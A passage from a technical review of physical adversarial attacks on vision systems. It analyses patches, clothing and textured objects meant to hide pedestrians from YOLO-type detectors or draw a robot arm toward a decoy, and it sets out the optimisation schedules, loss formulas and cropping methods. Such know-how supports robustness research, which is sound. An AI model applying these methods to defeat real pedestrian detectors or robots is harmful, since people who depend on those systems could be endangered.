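Older experiments suggest a weaker conflict, at least over narrower ranges. *Patch Attack Invariance* (2021) compares patches optimised at a single distance of 7 m with patches optimised over ranges of 6 to 8 m, 5 to 9 m and 4 to 10 m (the metres are nominal, since the scenes were simulated). Average success rose from 0.31 at the single distance to 0.53, 0.56 and 0.67 as the range widened. A strong conflict should have cancelled at least some of the benefit, but the averages show no such loss. However, the farthest distance in the widest range is only 2.5 times the nearest, compared with ten times in the pedestrian study. Even within the range used for optimisation,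 patches worked better when they appeared larger.

*Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) reports that patches optimised at a large scale were more likely to work at a small scale than the reverse. The first two premises can explain this. A pattern made for near views also has coarse shapes that a distant camera can record, while a pattern made for distant views has no useful texture for a near camera to record. The third premise fits less well, because if near and far views needed very different coarse shapes, the patches made at a large scale should have failed at a small one. But the result is only relative, so these patches may still have worked poorly at a small scale.

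### A toy case with two numbers

A made-up example shows why the order of the stages can matter. It is an illustration, not a model of any detector. Suppose that a pattern consists of just two numbers, a coarse amplitude $a$ and a fine amplitude $b$, and that

$$L_{\text{far}}=(a-1)^2,\qquad L_{\text{near}}=(a+b+1)^2$$

The far loss depends only on $a$ and is lowest at $a=1$. The near loss is lowest when $a+b=-1$. Without fine texture ($b=0$), the near loss would be lowest at $a=-1$, the opposite of the best value for the far view.

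We start with both numbers at zero and optimise for the far view. Gradient descent raises $a$ to 1 and leaves $b$ at 0. We then switch to the near view. The near loss responds equally to $a$ and $b$, so gradient descent lowers both by the same amount until $a=0$ and $b=-1$. The near loss is now zero, but the near stage has returned the far loss to its starting value of 1.

In the reverse order, the near stage lowers both numbers to $-0.5$. The far stage then raises $a$ to 1, which increases the near loss to 2.25. The table gives the end point of each procedure.

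| Procedure | $a$ | $b$ | Far loss | Near loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far, then near | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Near, then far | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Far, then near with $a$ held fixed | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both losses together | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Finishing with the near stage harms the far view less than finishing with the far stage harms the near view. The near stage splits its correction between $a$ and $b$, and only the change in $a$ affects the far view. The far stage changes only $a$, and that whole change affects the near view.

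Optimising for far views and then near views is still worse than optimising both losses together. It matches joint optimisation only when something protects the coarse part of the patch during the near stage. Repeating the two stages would also help, since a second round cuts the total loss from 1 to 0.25. Mixing near and far views in every batch is much like running very many short rounds.

The example leaves out the limits on printed colours. If $b$ cannot go below $-1$, no procedure can bring both losses to zero. The lowest possible total is 0.5, at $a=0.5$, while holding $a$ at 1 gives a total of 1. Protecting the coarse part can therefore raise the close-range loss by more than it lowers the long-range loss.

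The best joint solution is by definition the pattern with the lowest total loss, so no schedule can end with a lower total. A schedule can beat joint optimisation only if joint optimisation fails to find that pattern. This cannot happen in the toy case, where the total loss has a single low point. The loss of a real patch probably has many, and an early stage with only distant views may lead the search towards a better one.

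### Mostly far, then mostly near, with a penalty

Cheng and colleagues combined two techniques. The first, two-stage optimisation, changes the mixture of distances. In stage one, most images show distant pedestrians. Stage two begins with the finished pattern from stage one and uses mostly near images, with an added penalty for changes to the coarse shapes:

$$L_{\text{stage 2}}=L_{\text{adv}}+\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sigma_b\,\big\lVert G_b(p_1)-G_b(p_2)\big\rVert^2$$

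Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual attack loss, $p_1$ is the fixed pattern from stage one, and $p_2$ is the pattern being optimised. $G_b$ blurs a pattern by a different amount for each $b$, and $\sigma_b$ weights the penalty at that level of blur.

If stage two brightens every other pixel in a region and darkens the rest by the same amount, the blur averages these changes away and the penalty is close to zero. If stage two brightens the whole region instead, the change survives the blur and the penalty rises. The weights are larger for stronger blurs, which protects the broadest shapes the most. The coarse shapes can still move if that lowers the attack loss enough. In the toy case, the equivalent is adding a multiple of $(a-1)^2$ to the near loss. Gradient descent would then end at $a=1$ and $b=-2$, with both losses at zero.

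Their other technique is multi-scale cropping. During the optimisation, each simulated pedestrian carries a randomly chosen crop of the pattern. For near views, the team used smaller crops and pasted them in at a smaller size. A crop a quarter as wide as the pattern cannot contain a shape half as wide as the pattern, so near views have little direct influence on the overall layout.

The table shows the average ASR with and without the two techniques. All versions used the image converter.

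| Version | Digital test | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 56% | 65% |
| Two-stage optimisation only | 66% | Not tested |
| Both techniques | 73% | 74% |

In the digital test, two-stage optimisation added 10 points and the smaller crops added another 7. Together they added 9 points in the physical test, about half the digital gain. If the team printed the same pattern it had tested digitally, the simulation underestimated the simpler version by 9 points.

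The digital gain also depends on the choice of baseline. The 56% baseline matches the score of the better of the two patterns that differed only in their starting point. Measured from the other pattern, which scored 43%, the gain would be 30 points instead of 17.

These results support the combination of techniques more than the order of the stages, because two-stage optimisation changes the order, adds a penalty and alters the mixture of distances at once. The ablation (a test that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes) doesn't include a version with the stages reversed or one with the stages but without the penalty.

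The distance results suggest that Cheng and colleagues only reduced the conflict, although they conclude that their techniques resolved it. In the test from 5 to 50 m, the finished pattern was less than half as successful at 5 and 9 m as between 15 and 28 m. It remained weakest at close range even though near views dominated the last stage. Perhaps the penalty and the small crops restricted the near stage too much, or perhaps texture alone cannot hide a person who fills much of the frame. In either case, the fourth premise holds only in part.

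### Five stages for a robot arm

Lee and colleagues attacked a visuomotor policy, a neural network that turns camera images directly into robot movements. In their simulation, a gripper with a wrist camera has to reach a soup can, and the attacker puts a mustard bottle with an adversarial texture in the scene. The texture covers a solid object instead of a flat sheet, but distance poses much the same problem. As the gripper approaches the bottle, the texture grows in the image and its details become visible.

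The attack is meant to draw the gripper to the bottle. For each image, the policy outputs a movement. The main part of the loss measures how well that movement would serve the attacker:

$$L_{\text{pose}}=1-\cos(v,u)+0.1\,\lVert q_{\text{bottle}}-q_{\text{next}}\rVert$$

where $q_{\text{next}}$ is the position the gripper would move to, $v$ is the direction it would then face, and $u$ is the direction from there to the bottle. The loss is low when the gripper would end up close to the bottle and pointing at it. A smaller term rewards textures that make the policy's output depend more on the part of the image showing the bottle and less on the part showing the can.

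In each optimisation step, the program chooses starting positions for the gripper. The policy then moves it ten times in each of four simulated scenes, and the program uses the resulting images to update the texture. The optimisation takes 10,000 steps.

The schedule controls the starting distance, which ranges from 25 to 80 cm. In each of five stages, the program draws it from a Beta distribution, a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine where it peaks and how narrow the peak is. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If 0 stands for 25 cm, 1 stands for 80 cm and the scale between them is linear, the mean starting distance in centimetres is

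$$\bar r=25+55\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

| Stage | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Mean starting distance | Most likely starting distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.48 | 2.39 | 71.7 cm | 74.5 cm |
| 2 | 23.13 | 10.49 | 62.8 cm | 63.5 cm |
| 3 | 19.88 | 19.88 | 52.5 cm | 52.5 cm |
| 4 | 10.49 | 23.13 | 42.2 cm | 41.5 cm |
| 5 | 2.39 | 13.48 | 33.3 cm | 30.5 cm |

The linear scale is an assumption, but the last column supports it. Lee and colleagues report their results in five bands, each 11 cm wide, and the most likely distances fall exactly in the middle of those bands.

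Within a stage, the standard deviation of the starting distance is 4 to 5 cm, so neighbouring stages overlap and the change from far to near is gradual. In the last stage, however, only about 1% of starts are more than 47 cm away, and there is no penalty like Cheng and colleagues' to preserve the coarse shapes. This is the far-then-near procedure from the toy case, in which the near steps undo what the far steps achieved.

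### Results by order and starting distance

Lee and colleagues compared their schedule with the reverse order and with uniform sampling, which draws starting distances evenly from the whole range throughout. They used the same losses for all three and tested each texture in episodes of 60 movements. The table gives the targeted attack success rate (T-ASR), the share of episodes in which the robot went to the bottle.

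| Starting distance | Coarse-to-fine | Uniform sampling | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 36 cm | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.4% |
| 36 to 47 cm | 76.6% | 69.2% | 59.2% |
| 47 to 58 cm | 82.2% | 73.8% | 67.4% |
| 58 to 69 cm | 84.2% | 75.0% | 64.8% |
| 69 to 80 cm | 97.4% | 94.6% | 89.4% |
| Average | 80.4% | 73.7% | 67.0% |

The coarse-to-fine texture did best in every band. Its lead over uniform sampling averaged 6.6 percentage points. The lead was largest, at 9.2 points, for starts between 58 and 69 cm, and smallest in the farthest band, where uniform sampling already succeeded in 94.6% of episodes.

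The ranking is the same by ordinary ASR, which here means the share of episodes in which the robot failed to reach the can. It was 81.8% for coarse-to-fine, 75.4% for uniform sampling and 69.4% for the reverse order. Lee and colleagues used only starting positions from which the policy could reach the can without the attack, so the failure rate without the adversarial texture should be close to zero, and the ASR close to the attack gain.

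The toy case does not predict this pattern, because each procedure there ends with a perfect score at whatever distance came last. The reverse order finished with distant starts but did worst of the three in the farthest band, while the coarse-to-fine schedule finished with near starts and did best in that band. So the main explanation cannot be that late stages overwrite early ones.

Part of the answer may be that the bands refer to where an episode starts. A gripper that starts 75 cm from the bottle passes through all the nearer distances on its way, so a texture that works only from afar would attract it at first and stop attracting it partway there. According to Lee and colleagues, pictures of the textures show that the late coarse stage in the reverse order blurred the fine details learned earlier. Losing them would harm episodes from every starting distance, because all of them end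 close to the bottle.

All three textures did better when the robot started farther away, probably because a longer approach has more chances to go wrong. The coarse-to-fine texture had a weaker effect on each movement from farther away. The average change it caused in a single movement fell from 0.53 on the paper's scale for the nearest starts to 0.35 for the farthest. A separate test also supports this explanation. A texture optimised only to disturb the policy, without a target, almost never drew the robot to the bottle, but it made the robot miss the can in 34.4% of episodes that started in the farthest band, compared with 8% to 15% in the others.

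The size of single errors doesn't reliably predict the outcome either. The average change per movement was 0.45 with the coarse-to-fine texture, 0.31 with uniform sampling and 0.30 with the reverse order, yet the T-ASR of the last two differs by almost 7 points.

The schedule contributed about as much as the pose loss. Without the pose loss, the coarse-to-fine texture had a T-ASR of 73.8%, nearly the same as uniform sampling with all the losses. Removing the term about which part of the image matters lowered T-ASR by only 2.3 points.

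### Whether the schedule caused the gain

The 6.6-point difference is probably not due to chance in the choice of test episodes. The rates in the table are consistent with 500 episodes per band, or 2,500 per texture. If the episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 4 to 9 points. Lee and colleagues also report a second evaluation, apparently of the same texture under the same conditions, with a T-ASR of 79.1% instead of 80.4%. That 1.3-point gap is consistent with the estimated sampling error.

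Coarse-to-fine's lead could still be due to chance in the optimisation. Lee and colleagues report one result for each schedule and no repeated optimisations, so all 2,500 episodes in a column appear to test a single texture. The 13-point difference between starting points in the pedestrian study is twice the lead of coarse-to-fine over uniform sampling and about as large as its lead over the reverse order. Coarse-to-fine leads in all five bands, but this is weak evidence against chance, because a texture that happened to turn out well would probably do well in every band.

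The 13 points come from only two patterns on a different task, so they do not prove that the robot textures vary as much. Repeating the optimisations would show whether they do. Each texture took about five hours on one graphics card, so optimising five textures for each of the three schedules would take only about 75 hours.

Cheng and colleagues did not repeat the optimisation for their three physical trials either, and they report only averages, without error bars. The same doubt therefore applies to their 9-point physical gain from the schedule and the smaller crops.

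Some robot studies do report variation. *DRIFT* (2026), which describes a patch attack on a robot's wrist camera, gives a spread with each result. In one group of tasks, a random patch had an ASR of 8.8%, plus or minus 7.0 points. The spread depends on the number of episodes and on what changes between runs, so this figure can't be applied to other studies. But it does show that an average alone is weak evidence for a difference of a few points.

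Even if the gain is real, its cause is uncertain. Lee and colleagues write that optimising for several distances at once often leads to conflicting objectives, but they cite Cheng and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence of a conflict.

Another possible cause is how Lee and colleagues update the texture. They scale every update to the same length, whatever the size of the gradient. In a mixed batch, the views with the largest gradients mostly determine the update's direction, and those may well be the near views, where the bottle fills more of the image. In a stage with only distant starts, the distant views alone determine each full-length update. A schedule could therefore help by training on each distance separately. The order must also matter, unless chance explains why the reverse schedule, which separates the distances too, did worse than uniform sampling.

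Lee and colleagues also made textures from distant starts alone, which have simple shapes, and from near starts alone, which have intricate detail. The paper includes pictures of these textures but not their success rates, which would show how much the later stages add to the coarse shapes.

The result may not carry over to object detectors. A robot policy has no detection threshold, and each movement changes the next image, so small errors can build up over 60 movements. A 6.6-point difference in T-ASR can't be converted into a difference in how many pedestrians a detector misses. The farthest starting distance is also only 3.2 times the nearest, compared with ten times in the pedestrian study, although the gripper covers a wider range as it approaches the bottle. The trials on a real robot did not compare schedules.

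### Handling the conflict without a schedule

Neither comparison appears to have been replicated. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 deal with conflicting or uneven gradients in other ways. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) optimise a texture that covers a whole car, using views from all distances together. They correct the gradients instead of ordering the views.

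Their first correction deals with distance. When their renderer draws a distant car, it reads the colours of only a few scattered points on the texture, and only those points are updated. A near view updates many more. The team therefore copies each point's update to neighbouring points that received none, up to a set radius. A distant view then changes whole areas of colour instead of isolated dots, so it shapes the coarse part of the texture without a separate stage. The radius has to be moderate, because too large a radius spreads updates to places where they do not belong and weakens the attack.

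The other correction removes conflicts between views, chiefly views from different angles. The program sorts the gradients of a batch so that the view with the highest loss, on which the attack is doing worst, comes first. From each later gradient $g_i$, it subtracts whatever overlaps with the earlier ones:

$$g_i^{\perp}=g_i-\sum_{j<i}\frac{g_i\cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\lVert g_j^{\perp}\rVert^2}\,g_j^{\perp}$$

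It then averages the results. To first order, what remains of a later gradient no longer affects the losses of the views before it.

In the toy case, this has the same effect as protecting the coarse part. At the start, with $a=b=0$, the far gradient is $(-2,0)$ and the near gradient is $(2,2)$. Their dot product is $-4$, so they conflict. If the far view comes first, the subtraction turns the near gradient into $(0,2)$, which changes only the fine amplitude. If the near view comes first, its gradient still affects the coarse amplitude. Liang and colleagues use the current losses to set which view has priority, so neither distance is favoured throughout.

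The texture was optimised on YOLOv3 and also tested on Faster R-CNN. The attack's strength was measured by the detectors' average precision in a driving simulator, with a lower figure meaning a stronger attack.

| Version | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Neither correction | 11.75% | 40.95% |
| Copying updates to neighbouring points | 3.45% | 18.33% |
| Removing conflicts between views | 8.63% | 31.63% |
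| Both | 2.16% | 14.57% |

Filling in the sparse updates helped much more than removing conflicts. With both corrections, YOLOv3's average precision stayed between 1.24% and 3.87% at five distances from 5 to 15 m, compared with 60% to 91% for the unaltered car. So an attack can stay strong over a threefold range of distances without a schedule, at least in simulation and with a texture that covers most of the object.

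The ablation's final YOLOv3 figure of 2.16% is identical to the result at 10 m, which suggests that Liang and colleagues ran the ablation only at that distance. If so, it doesn't show which correction kept the attack strong at the other distances. The corrections add about 18% and 5% to the computing time of each step, so computing time is no obstacle to testing them against a schedule on the same detector and range. They compared their method with other camouflage methods, but describe none of them as using a distance schedule.

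Other recent methods weight models or moments differently. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) combines the gradients of several detectors so that they interfere less. *Tex3D* (2026), which describes textured objects that mislead robots, gives more weight to the moments that matter most in a task. In its example, the weight peaks when the robot grasps an object, when the camera is also likely to be close. Bagley and colleagues limit fine detail from the start by using single-colour regions, which they adjust during optimisation.

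Coarse-to-fine stages have helped with a related problem, altering a whole digital image so that a model describes it as a different one. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that removing the stages lowered average success on 100 image pairs from 81.4% to 77.6%.

A schedule can also reverse direction partway through. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) includes an experiment on ordinary network training with 50,000 small photographs, half of them made harder by a distracting element. Each run used every photograph once, and only the order differed. Going from easy to hard, or from hard to easy, gave the highest error. The best order began with easy photographs for 35% of the training, continued with all the hard ones and ended with the remaining easy ones.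 This result does not carry over directly to patch optimisation, because distant views are not simply the easy cases. But it raises the possibility that a patch would benefit from a final return to distant views, which neither Cheng and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tried.

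## Patterns and objects designed for several distances and angles

A coarse-to-fine schedule changes the order of the optimisation but doesn't restrict the pattern's form. Other attacks rely on the form of the pattern, or of the object carrying it, to work across distances and angles. A designer can cover a range of distances by reserving part of the pattern for near views or by leaving out detail that a distant camera would lose. Most designers cover a range of angles by putting the pattern on clothing or a solid object instead of a single flat sheet.

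### A small pattern inside a larger one

Zhao and colleagues used a poster with a nested patch to make YOLOv3 report a false stop sign. The whole poster has to pass for a stop sign from far away, but only its centre has to do so up close.

An appearing attack needs to trigger only one of YOLOv3's outputs. Zhao and colleagues always targeted the output for small objects, which they considered the easiest to fool because it relies on few pixels. A nearby poster is too large for that output, but a small part of it is not. For example, a centre a third as wide as the poster covers as many pixels at 8 m as the whole poster does at 24 m.

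The update rule depends on the poster's apparent size $s$ in the current view. Let $s_0$ be a threshold and $M$ a mask that is 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere. With the signs arranged so that each step lowers the loss $L$, the rule is

$$p\;\leftarrow\;\begin{cases}\operatorname{clip}\big(p-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_p L)\big) & s\leq s_0\\[4pt] \operatorname{clip}\big(p-\varepsilon\,M\odot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_p L)\big) & s> s_0\end{cases}$$

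The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel that changes moves by the same amount $\varepsilon$. Clipping keeps the colours within the valid range.

Training on near views changes only the centre, so it cannot damage the border that distant views rely on. Training on distant views can still change the centre, although Zhao and colleagues write that the two areas should not interfere with each other. If the centre is a third as wide as the poster, the border makes up eight ninths of the area, so distant views lose little when near-view training overwrites the centre. Nesting separates near and far views by their position on the patch, whereas a coarse-to-fine schedule uses the same area for both, at different levels of detail.

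The poster worked in over 80% of frames out to 25 m when filmed head-on and on a cloudy day. When filmed from a passing car, it worked in 63% to 81% of frames. Eykholt and colleagues had tested their appearing attack only out to about 3 m.

Zhao and colleagues did not test a poster without nesting, so it is unknown how much of this range comes from nesting. They measured what two of their other techniques contributed by leaving them out, but both belonged to the hiding attack. A single pattern optimised for all distances might have done as well as the nested one.

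The design wastes most of the poster's area close up, and it allows for only two sizes. It also does little to hide an object, because hiding one requires suppressing every output.

Relying on one output may also limit transfer to other detectors. Outdoors, the poster fooled Mask R-CNN in 56.2% of frames and Faster R-CNN in 48.2%, but SSD, another one-stage detector, in only 8.4%. SSD is poor at detecting small objects, which may explain why a pattern that resembles a small object has little effect on it. The surroundings also matter, since the poster fooled Mask R-CNN in only 2% of frames indoors.

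### The same shapes at several sizes

A self-similar pattern repeats its shapes at several sizes, so part of it looks like a smaller copy of the whole. Suppose each size is three times the next smaller one. When the camera moves three times as far away, the large shapes look as big as the medium ones did. Three sizes would then cover a ninefold range of distances.

Such a pattern needs simulated blur during the optimisation, so that only the large shapes affect the loss for distant views.

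The patterns of different sizes share one surface, and printed colors cannot be darker than black or lighter than white, so each pattern has less contrast than it would have alone.

Using a self-similar pattern also assumes that one shape fools the detector at every apparent size. This is plausible for an appearing attack that always targets the same detector output, but less so for hiding a person, who grows in the image as the camera approaches and is then picked up by a different output. A nested patch avoids the assumption because its centre does not have to resemble the whole. The argument for self-similar patterns here is geometric, and neither Zhao and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues tested it.

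### Fewer and larger areas of colour

The single-colour regions in the patches of Bagley and colleagues are called superpixels. They keep the optimisation from relying on fine texture.

In each round, an algorithm called SLIC sorts the patch's pixels into regions. It describes pixel $i$ by its position $s_i$ and colour $c_i$, and assigns it to the region $j$ whose average position $\bar s_j$ and colour $\bar c_j$ are closest:

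$$D_{ij}=\sqrt{\omega\,\lVert s_i-\bar s_j\rVert^2+\lVert c_i-\bar c_j\rVert^2}$$

A larger $\omega$ gives more weight to position and so makes the regions more compact. The program then repaints each region in its average colour, pastes the patch into photographs and runs the detector.

The choice of region is all or nothing, so it has no usable slope. Bagley and colleagues get round this by treating the regions as fixed while they compute the update. If $g_i$ is the gradient for the repainted pixel $i$, and region $j$ contains $n_j$ pixels, then the gradient for any original pixel $k$ in that region is

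$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_k}=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i\in j}g_i$$

Every pixel in a region changes by an amount based on the region's average gradient, which prevents fine texture from building up inside it. The next round sorts the pixels again, so the regions' boundaries can move.

The digital test used a standard set of pedestrian photographs and YOLOv2, the detector the patches were optimised on. A lower average precision means a stronger attack.

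| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random pixels | 92.23% |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24.97% |
| Same method without the printability penalty | 44.60% |
| Regions added after the optimisation | 30.64% |
| Superpixel patch with 4,000 regions | 22.23% |
| Superpixel patch with 3,600 regions | 16.28% |

The closest control for the superpixel patches is the 44.60% patch, which also had no printability penalty. The superpixel patches gain 22 to 28 points over it, but only 3 to 9 points over the usual version of the older method. A penalty meant for printing should make little difference in a digital test, so much of the 20-point gap between the two controls may be due to chance in the optimisation. If so, the smaller gains could be due to chance too.

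The best patches are also not very coarse. A square patch with 3,600 equal regions has 60 along each side, so it must appear at least 60 pixels wide to give each region one pixel. A 50 cm patch seen through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is that wide only out to about 8 m, or less than 3 m if the detector shrinks the frame to a third of its width. Larger regions would be distinguishable from farther away, but patches with fewer than about 1,000 regions had little effect in the same study.

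In their laboratory test with cardboard figures, Bagley and colleagues used a black screen and random noise as controls. They took the detector's highest score in each frame and averaged those scores for each patch. At most of the distances and angles tested, the superpixel patches lowered the scores more than the older patch did. These results appear only as graphs, so the average advantage is hard to state. With real people, both kinds of patch failed in most of the positions and poses tried.

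In digital tests, transfer to most detectors improved, but the older patch did better than both superpixel patches on the small version of YOLOv5. In physical tests, transfer was so weak that Bagley and colleagues did not report figures.

### Why a larger flat patch still fails from the side

Making a patch larger gives a distant camera more pixels, so it might seem to help with oblique views as well. It does restore some pixels, but it cannot undo the squeezing of the pattern. If a patch $W$ wide and $H$ tall grows by a factor $k$, its proportions in the image at angle $\theta$ are

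$$\frac{w}{h}=\frac{kW\cos\theta}{kH}=\frac{W}{H}\cos\theta$$

The factor $k$ cancels out. At 60 degrees, a patch twice the size appears as wide as the original did head-on, but twice as tall, so its shapes are still half as wide as they should be for their height. Stretching the pattern sideways before printing would correct this at 60 degrees but make it too wide head-on. Close to 90 degrees, a flat patch of any realistic size almost disappears. Larger patches also lost effectiveness at unfavourable angles in Yuan and Zhang's simulated scenes.

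Unlike a flat surface, a curved surface can always have some part facing the camera. On an upright cylinder, the part within an angle $\theta$ of head-on takes up a share $\sin\theta$ of the visible width, so about 71% of that width is within 45 degrees of head-on from any side. The attacker therefore needs a pattern that works whichever part of the surface faces the camera.

### Repeating patterns on clothing

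Adversarial clothing does this with a pattern that repeats across the cloth. The clothing made by Cheng and colleagues uses toroidal cropping, a method that Hu, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022). The pattern $p$ is a tile of $m$ by $n$ pixels whose opposite edges join up. In each round, the program picks a random offset $(u,v)$ and takes a crop $q$ that wraps around the edges:

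$$q(i,j)=p\big((i+u)\bmod m,\;(j+v)\bmod n\big)$$

It pastes this crop onto a photograph of a person and updates the tile. A tile can lower the average loss only if it works at every offset, so it doesn't matter which part of the cloth ends up on the chest or side.

Repetition limits the size of the shapes. A pattern that repeats every 25 cm contains no shape wider than 25 cm, however large the garment. At 40 m, one repeat is 6.25 pixels wide with the camera described above. Once the detector has shrunk the frame to a third of its width, the repeat is about 2 pixels wide, barely enough for one dark stripe and one light one. A layout that helps a patch work across angles can therefore make it harder for the patch to work at long distances.

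Cheng and colleagues combined the repeating layout with their simulated camera and their separate treatment of near and far views. They compared the resulting clothing with clothing made by the earlier method, whose pattern also repeats and covers the whole body. Both targeted YOLOv5. The table gives the average ASR over the seven distances used for the printed sheet.

| Clothing | Front and back | Side |
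|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 76% | 61% |
| Earlier repeating pattern | 37% | about 46% |
| Random pattern | near 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary clothes | near 0% | 0% |

The 46% is inferred from the new clothing's reported 15% advantage from the side, read as 15 percentage points. Both garments use a repeating pattern, so the new clothing's 39-point lead from the front and back must come from other parts of the method. The repeating layout seems to have worked in both cases, because the earlier clothing did no worse from the side than from the front.

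Covering the whole body added little from the front. The hand-held sheet averaged 74%, only 2 points less than the clothing. A garment probably helps most from the side, where a flat sheet would be edge-on to the camera. But Cheng and colleagues did not test the sheet from the side, and they give no results for angles between the front and the side.

The new clothing's lead hardly depends on the confidence threshold. Averaged over confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, it scored 78% from the front and back, while the earlier clothing scored 43%. The IoU threshold is more of a concern, because the new clothing's 76% score halves at the loosest setting. Cheng and colleagues do not give the earlier clothing's score at that setting, so the lead could be smaller there.

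### Textures optimised on a three-dimensional model

For a solid object, the attacker can optimise the pattern on a 3D computer model. The model's surface is made of small triangles, and the pattern is its texture, a flat image wrapped around them. A renderer, the program that draws the object, works out which part of the texture each pixel shows. A differentiable renderer also computes how each pixel would change if the texture changed slightly, so the attacker can calculate how the loss depends on the pattern from any viewpoint.

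Robot simulators usually cannot do this. Lee and colleagues therefore drew each image in two parts. The ordinary simulator drew the scene, a differentiable renderer drew the adversarial object, and a mask $M$ combined them:

$$I=(1-M)\odot I_{\text{sim}}+M\odot I_{\text{diff}}$$

Only the second term depends on the texture, so the update needs no gradient from the simulator. The drawback is that the two programs may render light and shadow differently. Lee and colleagues ran all their simulated tests with the simulator's own renderer, so their results include any loss from this mismatch.

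The method works for shapes other than the mustard bottle, but less well. Textures for a dog and a duck had T-ASRs of 60% and 63%, compared with 79% for the bottle. An attacker who uses a solid object also has to make a new texture for each shape.

Researchers have covered whole cars in this way since at least 2022, when Wang, Jiang and colleagues published *FCA* and Suryanto, Kim and colleagues published *DTA*. The car texture of Liang and colleagues, described earlier, is a 2025 example. Some of the pattern faces the camera whatever the viewing angle, but the attacker has to cover the car rather than attach a sheet to it.

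### A flat patch compared with a textured object

To find out how much the third dimension helps, Lee and colleagues also made a flat patch by optimising the top face of a thin block, using the same renderer and training environment as for their textured object. The table adds two calculated columns. The first is the cosine of the angle in the middle of each band, which is the share of a flat patch's area that remains visible. The second is the flat patch's T-ASR divided by the object's.

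| Viewing angle | Visible share of flat patch | Flat patch T-ASR | Textured object T-ASR | Flat ÷ object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10° | 1.00 | 73.0% | 78.0% | 0.94 |
| 10 to 20° | 0.97 | 61.4% | 74.0% | 0.83 |
| 20 to 30° | 0.91 | 54.8% | 62.0% | 0.88 |
| 30 to 40° | 0.82 | 46.4% | 64.0% | 0.73 |
| 40 to 50° | 0.71 | 31.0% | 60.0% | 0.52 |
| 50 to 60° | 0.57 | 27.0% | 51.0% | 0.53 |
| 60 to 70° | 0.42 | 15.0% | 40.0% | 0.38 |
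| 70 to 90° | 0.17 | 10.6% | 34.2% | 0.31 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to the object's larger and steadier image. The last column fits this explanation fairly well. The ratio should fall with the cosine of the viewing angle if the object's rate reflects how hard the robot is to mislead from each angle and the flat patch succeeds in proportion to its visible area. It roughly does so up to 70 degrees.

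But the shapes on a flat patch also narrow with the cosine of the viewing angle. When the patch loses half its visible area, its shapes are squeezed to half their width, whereas some of the object's texture faces the camera almost squarely from any side. A fair test would enlarge the flat patch at each angle until it covered as many pixels as the object. Any remaining gap would be due to distortion or to the object's shape. Lee and colleagues report no such test, so visible area could explain most of the gap without being its only cause.

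Giving the pattern a solid shape reduced the sensitivity to angle but did not remove it. The object's T-ASR still falls from 78% to 34.2%, although the object never turns edge-on. The robot may see the soup can better from low angles, or the optimisation may have included fewer low views.

The gap is smaller by ordinary ASR, which counts every failure to reach the can. Between 70 and 90 degrees, ASR was 44.2% for the flat patch and 56.6% for the object. With the flat patch, the robot reached neither the can nor the patch in about a third of the episodes. The badly foreshortened pattern could therefore still disrupt the robot, even though it rarely steered it toward the patch.

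The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Lee and colleagues state that they ran 500 episodes per setting, but the object's rates in the first seven bands are all whole percentages, which would be very unlikely with 500 episodes but expected with 100. With 100, each of those rates would be uncertain by about 10 points either way. That uncertainty is too small to explain the gaps of 24 to 29 points beyond 40 degrees.

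### Training on flat photographs and rendered people together

Photographs and rendered models have different strengths for making adversarial clothing. Photographs show many different people, but the program pastes a flat patch onto them. A rendered person can turn around in folded clothes, but a few models do not represent the variety of real people. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *AdvReal*, used both in every round and added up the losses:

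$$L=L_{\text{photo}}(p)+L_{\text{render}}(p)+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(p)$$

The last term penalises rough texture. In the photographs, the program pastes the patch onto the middle of each person. For the rendered people, it bends the clothes most where the simulated stress is greatest, sets a size and direction to fit a street scene, and adjusts the brightness and contrast to match the background. It also randomly perturbs some of the detector's layers so that the patch does not depend too closely on one network.

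In simulation, a patch made using YOLOv2 had an ASR of 89% on that detector and averaged 67% on seven others. Hu and colleagues' repeating pattern was the next best on those seven, averaging 40%. In the physical test, people wore tops and trousers printed with the patches and stood 2, 3 and 4 m from the camera. The table shows the ASR on YOLOv5 in good light, rounded to whole percentages.

| Pattern | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |
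|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 81% | 35% | 27% |
| Repeating pattern of Hu and colleagues | 97% | 82% | 21% |
| T-SEA, a patch method from 2023 | 84% | 94% | 81% |
| AdvReal, made on YOLOv2 | 81% | 93% | 97% |
| AdvReal, made on YOLOv5 | 84% | 95% | 97% |

The two older patterns in the first rows lost effectiveness quickly with distance, while the AdvReal patches did slightly better at 4 m than at 2 m. Huang and colleagues conclude that distance has little influence on their attack, but their farthest test distance is only twice the nearest. T-SEA held up almost as well without joint training, and in poor light it did better at 4 m than either AdvReal patch in the table. When Cheng and colleagues tested their own version of T-SEA from 3.5 to 41 m, it averaged 42%, so a test that ends at 4 m is weak evidence about longer distances.

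The comparison also puts the repeating pattern at a disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues printed nearly all the designs as separate patches of the same total area. This controls for area but removes the continuous cover that a repeating pattern relies on. There were about 37 images for each pattern and distance, so one image changes a rate by nearly 3 percentage points.

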